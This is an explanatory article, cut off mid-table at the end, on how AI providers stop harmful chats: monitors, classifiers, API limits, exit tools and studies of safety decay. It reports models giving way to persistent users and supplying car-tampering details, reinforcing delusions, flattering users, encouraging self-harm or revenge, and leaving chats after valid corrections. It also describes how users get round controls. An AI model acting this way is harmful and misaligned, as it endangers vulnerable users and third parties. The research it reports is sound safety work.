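# How AI providers stop or restrict harmful conversations when the model does not

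## What it means for a provider to stop a conversation

An AI chatbot answers written messages using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company that runs the model is its provider, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, but they also use outer controls, which are measures outside the model's own replies that can halt, restrict or end a conversation. A classifier may cut off a reply partway through, or an employee may suspend an account. The provider may also pass a request to a different model or close a chat after a set number of messages.

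Each control's capabilities depend on where it operates between the user's screen and the provider's records, and on whether the provider runs that part of the system.

### A chat that worsens over 60 turns

In an invented example, a man who has lost his warehouse job opens a chat to get help with a letter of complaint. A turn is one message from him or the model, so his turns are odd-numbered and the model's are even-numbered. The first 20 turns are about the letter and unemployment benefit. At turn 21 he writes that his old supervisor ought to learn what fear feels like. At turn 27 he asks how to find out where the supervisor lives. The model declines at turn 28 and offers help with a legal claim instead. At turn 29 he tries again, now saying that he needs the address to serve court papers.

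At turn 41 he asks how a character in a short story might tamper with a car, and at turn 42 the model writes the scene. In his next messages he asks for more accuracy. At turn 51 he mentions that he has not slept for four days and that the chatbot is the only one on his side, and the model agrees that the supervisor ruined his life. At turn 59 he asks for the details about the car without the story, and the model replies at turn 60.

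Researchers measure the length of such conversations in different ways. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) numbers messages from zero and calls the number "depth", so its conversations of depth 101 contain 102 messages, 51 from each side. If a message and its answer were counted as one turn, the man's chat would have 30 turns.

### The path of one message

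The model keeps no memory between replies, so when the man sends turn 59, the software also supplies the earlier messages and the model reads them again. Those earlier messages are the context. Anthropic tells developers that, by default, they must send the full history with every request. By turn 59, the context includes the refusal from turn 28, the scene from turn 42, and every concession since.

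A provider can first intervene by checking the input. A monitor, an automatic classifier that runs separately from the model's reply, scores the message or the whole conversation for harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes two tiers of monitoring for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier decides only whether the content touches one of those subjects. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, matches the content to a list of threats and blocks whatever counts as high risk. A question about tampering with a car belongs to none of those subjects, so the man's provider would need another monitor for violence. Anthropic runs several monitors at once, each for a particular type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

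A flag is a monitor's signal that something may be harmful. It may not lead to any action, and users often don't notice it. In OpenAI's first tier, a flag only sends the content to the second tier. At Anthropic, a flag can change how Claude answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the conversation. In what the company calls a narrow set of cases, it can prevent Claude from answering.

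Next the model writes its reply, in which it may refuse to do what the user asked. A refusal is the model's own decision, but the provider can also intervene at this stage. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then either resumes the text or ends it.

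An output check can catch harmful replies that an input check could only predict. The model might respond to turn 59 with a set of instructions or a paragraph of concern, and an input check runs before either is written. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that the company's classifiers can act before any text appears or partway through a reply. If they act partway through, the developer should discard the partial reply.

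The last stage is the account record, where controls work more slowly. OpenAI sends accounts that reach certain biological, chemical or cyber risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate. It uses this method for possible cyber misuse and for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The record matters because the man can close the chat at turn 60 and open an empty one the next morning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" as one way to address this. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern.

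### Why a refusal leaves the conversation open

The software handles the refusal at turn 28 like any other reply. The text box still works, so the man can try again by typing one more sentence. The refusal also helps his second attempt, because he has learned from it which purpose to deny.

Salmani and Lewis tested this situation in an experiment. One copy of a model played a user with a fixed harmful aim and kept writing to a second copy, whatever the second copy answered. Most studies of attacks stop at the first unsafe reply, but Salmani and Lewis continued scoring replies after it. For all three models and both harmful requests they tried, the share of safe replies was lower at the end than at the start. The experiment did not include a provider's monitors, so it tested only the models' own refusals. They conclude that developers need safeguards that work on whole conversations.

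A provider stops a conversation when it halts a reply, pauses the chat or closes it, so that the conversation cannot simply go on. Anthropic's developer documentation calls a stop by a classifier a "refusal", which is slightly confusing because it is a separate event from a reply in which Claude itself declines. When the classifier stops a reply, the developer receives a technically successful response with "refusal" in the field for why the text ended. Under Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or rephrase the offending turn or clear the history, since otherwise the refusals continue. The developer doesn't have to remove anything after Claude's own refusal.

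### Chat app, API and downloaded model

A provider runs every part of its own chat app, including the display, the stored chat history and the user's account. It could lock the text box after turn 60, show the man a telephone number, and add a note to his next chat.

Suppose instead that he is using another company's job-advice service, which reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. The advice company now controls the interface and typically keeps the history. The provider receives a request containing 59 messages and either replies or declines to. It can also cut off the advice company's access. It generally cannot close the man's chat, because the chat is on the advice company's system, and that company can delete turn 59 and continue from turn 58.

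OpenAI documents this limit for a monitor that looks for AI agents acting beyond their users' instructions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but some API requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. For those requests, it can raise an alert but cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation. A monitor for harmful chats would presumably face the same technical obstacle.

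The provider may not know who is writing, either. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without restricting the whole service. Anthropic leaves it to developers to pass such identifiers, and advises them to warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break its rules. Some customers also have "zero data retention" terms, which restrict what the provider stores. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, existing safeguards in such deployments check each request individually, while a new OpenAI system analyses related activity for patterns. OpenAI argues that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. A single API request can still carry a long history, as the man's does, but the older safeguards miss the connections between requests.

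The provider of an open-weight model cannot stop conversations on copies that other people run. It has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No message reaches the provider, so it has nothing to flag and no account to suspend. It can influence these conversations only through the training it did before release and the tools it gives away. OpenAI, for instance, has published teen-safety policies for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety classifier, but a developer has to install the classifier and decide what to do when it flags something. If the man runs a copy at home without such tools, the only safeguard is the model's own refusals.

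### The controls compared

The table sorts the main controls by who or what makes the decision. "Clock" covers any rule based on the number of minutes or turns, regardless of content. The table includes the model's refusal and the exit tool for comparison. The provider supplies the exit tool, but the model decides when to use it to close a chat. Anthropic announced its version in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025).

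| Control | Who decides | What it affects | How the user can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Model | One reply | By writing the next message |
| Exit tool | Model | The chat | At Anthropic, in a new chat at once, or by editing an earlier message |
| Extra instructions to the model | Monitor | One or more replies | In the same chat |
| Blocked or halted reply | Monitor | One reply | On Anthropic's API, after the developer changes or clears the history |
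| Fallback to a different model | Monitor | One or more replies | In the same chat, with another model answering |
| Paused or ended chat | Monitor | The chat | With OpenAI's monitor for agents, by reviewing and resuming in some products; never after a stop through the API |
| Reminder to take a break | Clock | The chat | By carrying on |
| Limit on turns or time | Clock | The chat | In a new chat or after a wait, depending on the rule |
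| Stricter settings or loss of some capabilities | Monitor or human | The account | In the same account, with less help on risky subjects |
| Warning, suspension or ban | Human, or an automated system | The account | After a warning, as before; after a ban, not with that account |

Journalists and vendors sometimes call this sort of control a "kill switch", an informal term with no fixed meaning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it to emergency brakes for autonomous agents, to a Salesforce product that can halt anything from a single request to a company's whole account, and to a proposal for chips that would not run without authorisation. According to the same article, there is "no actual red button". A writer for Vice used the term for Claude's exit tool, then doubted whether it was appropriate.

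The doubts were justified, because most measures in the table affect one reply or one chat. The same model keeps answering everyone else, and will usually answer the same person in a new chat. A ban goes further but also leaves the model running.

### Two kinds of harm

The man's chat contains two problems that call for different treatment. At turn 59 he is seeking dangerous help that he could use against the supervisor, so the provider protects the supervisor by withholding it. Halting the reply does that well if the provider stops it before it gives the details.

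At turn 51 the conversation may be harming the man himself, even without giving him any forbidden information. He is exhausted and isolated, and the replies keep confirming his grievance. Salmani and Lewis cite a lawsuit over an adolescent who reportedly formed a months-long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and later died by suicide. The suit alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect suicidal discussions and sometimes reinforced them. They note that such accounts do not establish causation. Closing a chat that does this kind of damage removes the influence, but it may also end the only conversation the person is having. Anthropic directs Claude not to use its exit tool where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, which would keep the chat open for this man whether the risk was to himself or to someone else.

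The two kinds overlap. A suicidal person who asks about methods is both seeking dangerous help and in danger, which is one reason to withhold the method but keep the conversation going. OpenAI uses a similar but not identical division, reporting results for suicide and self-harm separately from results for harm to others. After its 2026 update, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in the self-harm tests and by 16% in the tests on harm to others. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, run on the model that was then ChatGPT's default, the gains were 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These are OpenAI's own figures, from cases it designed to be difficult, and without the starting rates readers cannot tell which kind of case it now handles better. The figures suggest that progress on one kind does not necessarily carry over to the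 other.

Proposals for what should happen after a flag make similar distinctions. NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* would refer cases to the authorities only for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, and only after human review. It lets the provider decide how to handle content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and it lists 988, the American crisis line, as a possible referral for cases linked to a personal crisis. The man at turn 59 could fit any of these three categories, depending on how a reviewer reads the previous 58 messages. A monitor that returns a single "harm" score would give the reviewer little help in choosing between them.

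## Why models fail to stop long conversations

In the invented chat, the model had the same weights at turn 60 as at turn 28, when it refused, but its context now included several of its own concessions.

### How earlier replies shape later ones

A model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so its earlier replies affect the next one. When the man asks for more accuracy after turn 42, the context already contains a scene about tampering with a car, and another version of the scene fits that text more naturally than a refusal would. Each new version is then added to the context, which makes the next one fit even better.

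Salmani and Lewis suggest several reasons why long conversations might weaken refusals. Models tend to accommodate positions that users have taken, so one concession may make the next more likely. Models also use information unevenly across a long context, so a refusal at turn 28 may have little effect on the reply at turn 60. Training may add to the problem, because developers mostly train refusals on short examples and judge each reply in isolation. Models therefore get little practice at refusing after 40 messages of cooperation.

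Something similar can happen without any forbidden request. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes it in conversations where a user becomes emotionally attached to a chatbot. The user treats the chatbot as a friend in some small way, the chatbot accepts this, and the user's next message builds on it. After enough of these steps, the chatbot accepts a relationship it would have refused at the start.

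### The decline over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis measured how refusals weakened in three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They used two harmful requests, whose wording they have kept private. One was for specialised medical advice, such as dosing, that should normally come from a professional, and the other was for dangerous information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, an automatic safety classifier, marked each reply to the simulated user as safe or unsafe.

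For short conversations, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every step. This produced 2,048 paths by depth 11, the model's sixth reply, and they scored every reply on every path. Branching much further would have taken too much computation, so for long conversations they ran 2,500 unbranched paths for each model and request, each to depth 101, the model's 51st reply.

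| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply (depth 11) | Safe at 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell by about 47 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by about 19 more over the next 45 replies. The drop began around depth 3 or 4, near the model's second reply. A provider that waited until a conversation was long to check it would have missed most of the decline.

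Llama Guard also scored the simulated user's messages. After depth 30 to 40, it rated about half or more of them safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation affects the replies, which should have improved too if they depended only on the latest message. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a classifier can rate a message safe even when it indirectly serves a harmful aim.

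These percentages are a poor guide to what ordinary users would see. Few people would make the same request 50 times, as the simulated user did. The experiment covered only three small models and two requests. It also used only one judge, which may have marked replies more harshly because of the hostile conversation around them. People might reasonably disagree with some of its verdicts, especially on the medical request. Length, repetition and earlier concessions all increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that a model can refuse reliably at first and then stop refusing when the user does nothing more than persist.

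### Recognising distress without acting on it

A model may fail to step in because it has not detected the danger. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation by simulating users whose distress grew over 16 turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. Their 30 invented personas drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each persona had two equally distressed versions, one of which also held a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. In the last four turns, both versions disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone.

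The researchers counted a reply as an intervention if it directed the user towards professional or social support. OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, intervened at least once during those last four turns in 66% of the conversations without delusions, but in only 22% of those with them. For Qwen3-30B the figures were 37% and 11%. In conversations where distress rose at an even pace, the share of OLMo's replies that counted as interventions fell from 37.2% to 8.3%.

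In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to assess the user's distress before replying. In the final four turns, the models reported moderate distress in 88–99% of delusional turns and 94–100% of the others. Aquilina and colleagues call this a "recognition-intervention gap" because the models could identify the distress but often did nothing about it. The name is slightly too strong, since the models were told to assess distress in these runs and may not have done so in the ordinary ones.

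The direct instruction reduced harmful replies when users were only distressed, but not when they were also delusional. The models agreed with users' delusions less often when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote themselves guidance on how to reply. But this depends on an accurate assessment, and some models often got it wrong. OLMo missed 80% of delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns that contained only distress. A provider that asked either model to monitor its own chats for delusions would get a lot of errors.

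In delusional conversations, models were also less likely to intervene the longer they had accepted the user's premises without challenge (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations with distress alone, the correlation was weakly positive (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues hypothesize that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. How quickly distress escalated made almost no difference to the average result.

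The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusional content in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for the three smaller open-weight models. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when delusions were present.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for the data company Scale AI and found that the stronger ones still have a version of the gap. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and revised a checklist for each of what a good reply should do. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step on the checklist for connecting the user with help, such as a particular crisis service.

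UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis*, which relays a report by TIME, makes this result sound worse than it is. Most of the replies counted in the 35.3% offered some route to human help, though not everything the clinicians had asked for. In 18% of these conversations, the model offered no route in its final reply, and in 5.5% it offered none at any point. These are roughly 6% and 2% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis, and even 2% is worrying when the subject is suicide.

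Models did much better at avoiding harm than at giving support. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for harmless replies but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. A test that measures only refusals or harmful text would not detect this gap. The best model reached 74.6% on calming the situation, so most of the others could improve with existing technology.

*DistressBench* is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length. Its multi-turn conversations scored 68.5%, against 74.2% for single messages, and UA.News quotes a Scale AI manager as saying that results were worse in long conversations. However, 416 of the 419 multi-turn conversations had exactly three user messages, and they were separate scenarios, not longer versions of the single-message ones. The researchers do not offer a cause for the lower score because clinicians could not agree reliably on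 which turns had gone wrong.

Twenty longer transcripts each contain about 40 exchanges between a person trying to provoke failures and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Eighteen contain at least one violation. The most common, in 15 transcripts, is sycophantic engagement, in which the model flatters the user or goes along with them. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show how far into a conversation the model failed.

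### Evidence from real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An automatic classifier labelled the messages, and two researchers read every message it marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels and 82 of the 133 violent ones.

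After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as a third in its introduction but 17% in the main text of its results. The 17% may be a slip, since it nearly matches the rate for discouraging violence.

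In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. A monitor that checked only for practical instructions might have let that reply through.

In the logs, emotional attachment was linked to longer conversations. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may become more attached. But the median conversation had 14 messages, so these users' problems often extended over many fairly short chats. The researchers selected people who had come to harm, so their figures don't measure how common such harm is among users in general.

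Researchers also cannot tell from a log how the model would have replied with less history. Many of the same researchers tested this in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), using 589 real conversation histories from 18 people and varying how much of the history each model could read before replying. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. With 350 more messages of earlier conversation, the rate rose to 41.1%.

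This is better evidence for an effect of history than the simulations provide, because the users' words are real and the researchers varied how much of the conversation came before them. However, the chatbot each person originally used wrote the earlier replies, so the model under test inherits concessions it might never have made. The result still applies directly to any provider that moves a conversation to a different model partway through, since the new model also inherits the old one's replies.

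*DelusionEval* found that newer models were not reliably better than older ones. Every model family had substantial rates of the behaviours it measured, but the differences between companies were large. In the tests of delusional content, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed a delusion in 12.3% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%.

### Models that become more cautious

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. According to Moore and colleagues, the company described changes to ChatGPT that month, including references to crisis hotlines and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. OpenAI's 2026 update continues that work. Outside tests are a useful check on the company's own results.

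*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that long conversations need not make a model less safe. In the test, a researcher played "Lee", a fictional man with depression, dissociation and social withdrawal who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, the team compared five models at the first message, after 50 turns, and after all 116 turns.

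GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro formed the high-risk group, and they became less reliable as the context grew. GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness at the start, but by the end it was calling itself an emergent mind. When Lee considered stopping his medication, GPT-4o proposed keeping a record of what he perceived without the medication. Grok encouraged him when he raised suicide.

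GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present his beliefs as fact and offered to help him write that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed support. Claude urged him to step away and call someone. Both models seem to have treated the longer history as evidence that Lee was unwell. PC Gamer quotes Nicholls as calling delusional reinforcement "a preventable alignment failure, not an inherent property of the technology".

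The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 supports him, although the study is narrow. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises it for testing only five models and for using an adaptive script, which gives less control over the input each model receives. It also notes that Lee's delusions were not about the AI itself, whereas many real users in the logs believed their chatbot was sentient.

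*CoMPASS* gives similar results for emotional attachment. Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users in 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models. In the hardest condition, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it and depended on it for decisions. The Gemini and Grok models reinforced this attachment more with each exchange. Reinforcement stayed level for GPT-5, rose slightly for GPT-5-nano, and stayed level or fell for the two Claude models. Each company's two models tended to behave alike whatever their size, which suggests that training choices matter more than size.

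The size of these differences is uncertain. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, judged the replies separately and ranked the eight models in almost the same order. But the most reinforcing model scored 7.1 times as high as the least reinforcing one with Claude as judge, and only 2.4 times as high with GPT. The two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 main comparisons. The simulated user could give up when a model kept resisting, so some of the safest models had fewer long conversations to judge.

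Greater caution can also have drawbacks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 110 people who talked with GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Over the weeks, the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When no outside event was behind the distress, the model increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere instead of challenging what they had said. A safety test that counted referrals would score this as an improvement, but users might feel that the chatbot was losing interest.

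### What a first refusal predicts

If safety can move in either direction as a conversation continues, a refusal at the start may be a poor guide to how it will end. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Useless but Safe?* with 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. They ran 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, counting both speakers, with an average of four replies from the model. In some conversations the user explained the innocent purpose after the first reply. In others the user objected, rephrased the request or said very little. A judge model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply.

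When users explained themselves, conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with about the same harm score as those that began with a helpful answer, between 3.0 and 3.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a firm first refusal provides no lasting safety advantage. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of harmful first replies of the 14 models, at 4.3%, but 22.4% of its conversations contained a harmful reply by the end. The increase was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 7.9% to 12.2%, and larger for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 9.4% to 65.0%.

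Part of this rise comes from the scoring. A conversation with several replies has more chances to contain a bad one, so its worst score would tend to increase even if the model behaved the same way throughout. Harm also rose in the conversations without explanations, but less, which suggests that the explanations themselves made a difference. The researchers' statistical analysis also found that safer first replies tended to precede safer conversations. A first refusal is therefore some evidence that the rest of the chat will be safe, but not enough for a provider to assume it.

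Users' explanations also made the models much more useful. GPT-OSS-120B supplied 10.5% of the information that users legitimately needed in its first reply. Over the whole conversation, it supplied 52.5% with an explanation and 15.3% without one. A provider that ended every chat at the first refusal would deny most of that benefit to people who had worded an innocent question badly.

Every user in this study had an innocent purpose, so the study cannot show whether a model can tell a true explanation from a false one. At turn 29, the man in the invented chat says he needs his supervisor's address to serve court papers. Someone with a real court case could send the same sentence, and the model could judge whether it was true only from the rest of the conversation.

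## When the model itself can end the chat

A model with an exit tool can end a chat as well as refuse requests. It writes a command, with or without ordinary text before it, and the app then closes the chat. Anthropic introduced such a tool for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its consumer chat apps in August 2025.

### How Claude's exit works

Claude reads a description of the tool along with the conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reproduces this description from an image that a user posted online. According to the description, the tool closes the conversation and prevents further messages. Further instructions allow Claude to use it only as a last resort, after many attempts at redirection and an explicit warning to the user.

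Typically, a user persists with abuse or harmful requests while Claude refuses and tries to redirect the conversation. Once several attempts have failed and there seems to be no prospect of a productive exchange, Claude can warn the user and end the chat. It can also end a chat at the user's request, after checking that the user understands this is permanent.

When the model ends a chat, it permanently closes only that thread. The user cannot send new messages there, but their other chats still work and they can open a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

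A branch keeps everything that came before the edited message. If Claude had ended the invented chat at turn 60, the man could have reworded turn 59 and continued with the car scene from turn 42 still in the context. A new chat would start without any of that context. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations* pointed out that Anthropic deliberately left both options open to users after Claude ends a chat.

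People disagree about whether providers should ever cut off a person in crisis. Claude is instructed to stay in a conversation when there is an imminent risk of harm, which also prevents it from ending some of the most dangerous chats. If a user seems likely to attack his supervisor, for example, the supervisor's safety depends on Claude's refusals and on any monitors the provider runs.

### The welfare reason

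Anthropic developed the tool mainly out of concern for model welfare, since an AI system might have experiences or interests that matter morally. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and described the tool as a low-cost precaution in case it does.

The supporting evidence came from tests before Opus 4's release. Claude showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations, it tended to leave harmful exchanges when it could. These behaviours appeared mainly when users persisted after repeated refusals, and Anthropic set the conditions for using the tool accordingly.

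A model trained to avoid harm might behave this way whether or not it felt anything. Its own account of its feelings doesn't settle the matter, because training shapes that account too. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model raised this concern about its own answers in 83% of interviews. Claude Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time, according to *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's blog post about that model's welfare assessment.

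The argument for the exit therefore depends heavily on its having few drawbacks. If it barely inconveniences users, even a small chance that it prevents suffering could justify it. Ensign and colleagues list several possible drawbacks, including that the model might interrupt a valuable conversation, the engineering work might be pointless, and having the tool might lead a model to expect a hostile user. The editing feature reduces the first drawback but makes the exit easier to get around.

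The Mythos Preview interviews offer only modest support for letting models end chats. The model suggested making an exit tool available everywhere it is deployed, but said it would usually rather help abusive users than leave them. Anthropic separately asked five models to choose between a change to their own treatment and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. On average, they chose the ability to end interactions 23% of the time, less often than any other change. They chose the ability to form lasting relationships 88% of the time.

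Another argument for letting the model end a chat does not depend on model welfare. In the same forum discussion, a commenter argued that people may carry habits from chatbots into their dealings with others, so it would be better if abusive behaviour had consequences.

### Which chatbots can leave

Anthropic's announcement covered only Opus 4 and 4.1, and the evidence about later models conflicts. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Opus 4.7 to list every tool it had in the chat app. The list had 23 tools, none of them for ending a conversation. But *Tag Structure*, a user's unverified outline of a Claude system prompt, includes a section about an exit tool. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the conflict because Anthropic publishes its system prompts but not its tool descriptions, and a model's list of its own tools may be incomplete.

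Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did not give the model a tool to end chats when the company assessed Mythos Preview. According to *Section 5*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, Mythos Preview consistently raised the lack of this tool as one of its main concerns in three long interviews.

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature that lets Claude end a chat, even when discussing very controversial subjects, but it did not say how often Claude ended chats. The later figures on models' preferences don't show this either, because they come from hypothetical choices rather than chats that Claude ended.

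Other large providers do not appear to offer an equivalent. OpenAI, Google and Meta had no publicly documented exit tool as of May 2026, according to Mehta's *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*. Smaller companies can build their own on top of a provider's model. Auren/Seren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets Claude block a user from all conversations and choose how long the block lasts. Blocks become longer after repeated or very serious violations and can be permanent. This is much stronger than Anthropic's measure, which lets the user start a new conversation immediately.

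Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations as early as 2023, for reasons unrelated to welfare. According to a copy of its instructions that a user posted that April, the model had to "stop responding and end the conversation" whenever there was confrontation, stress or tension with the user. In an earlier copy, it had to disengage gracefully from adversarial users. An automatic classifier or a separate cap on turns could also end a chat, so users could not always tell what had ended it.

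Users complained that Bing ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. We can't tell from the complaints how often it happened, but the instruction was very broad. A user who has to repeat a valid correction to a chatbot could easily create "tension". Anthropic requires repeated redirection and a warning first, which makes an exit less likely in such cases.

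### How often models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues offered models an exit in three ways. In the first, the model could call a tool, and in the second, it could write a special word. In the third, the researchers asked the model after each reply whether it wanted to stay or leave, then removed the question and answer before continuing. In all three cases, they told the model that its choice would not affect the conversation.

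The tool and the special word depend on instructions at the start, which may stop affecting the model in a long conversation. The repeated question avoids this but requires much more computation, and models sometimes misinterpreted it. For instance, if a user had been asking for translations, the model might translate the question instead of answering it. Such mistakes accounted for 22% of one model's apparent exits.

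The researchers tested three open-weight models on real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. The tested model replied to every user message, and a conversation counted as an exit if the model left at any point. Exit rates ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the collection of conversations.

These rates are probably too high, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model. In a separate test, continuing from another model's replies raised exit rates by up to four times, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They estimated that models would leave 0.06–7% of real conversations after allowing for this and for the misunderstood questions. Even after these corrections, the highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest. The method also changed which requests led a model to leave, so a provider could not use one method's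 results to predict another's.

For a wider comparison, Ensign and colleagues wrote 1,630 single requests, 1,460 of them harmful. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. Most models therefore stayed in most of these conversations, even though the researchers had written many of the requests to be cartoonishly evil.

Models also left conversations for bad reasons. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out an error. It also left emotional conversations, including some about mental health and writer's block, citing its difficulty with the subject. A provider that let it act on these choices would sometimes cut off distressed users.

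Leaving and refusing were different behaviours. In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, the model left without refusing. This figure is partly an estimate, because a model that uses the tool may write nothing else, leaving no reply to check for a refusal. The researchers instead measured the refusal rate without the tool and combined it with the rate of leaving.

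The difference grew with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model abandon its refusals. On two small Qwen models, they reduced refusals but tended to increase exits, and the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. Editing one of the models to suppress refusals had a similar effect with some exit methods, but with the repeated question, exits fell in two of the three edited versions.

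### Why the exit is a weak safeguard

Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, called the tool "one of the strongest safety interventions in the chatbot industry" and suggested that it could make jailbreaks harder. It could help against the simple persistence that Salmani and Lewis tested, since closing the chat after the third refusal would prevent the next 40 attempts in that context. A user could open a new chat, but the model is most reliable at the start of a conversation.

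But Claude may end a chat only after several attempts at redirection have failed, so it has to keep resisting long enough to make them. A model that gives in by its second reply, as some did in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, hasn't made several attempts, and the conversation may look productive. The model in the invented chat would have had little reason to leave once it was helping with the car scene.

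Mehta tested a homemade tool that let Claude Sonnet 4.6 end a conversation, with conditions of use paraphrased from Anthropic's. Simulated users followed scripts of five to eight messages and never backed down. The table covers the 96 conversations in which the model had the tool.

| Type of conversation | Conversations | Ended by the model |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
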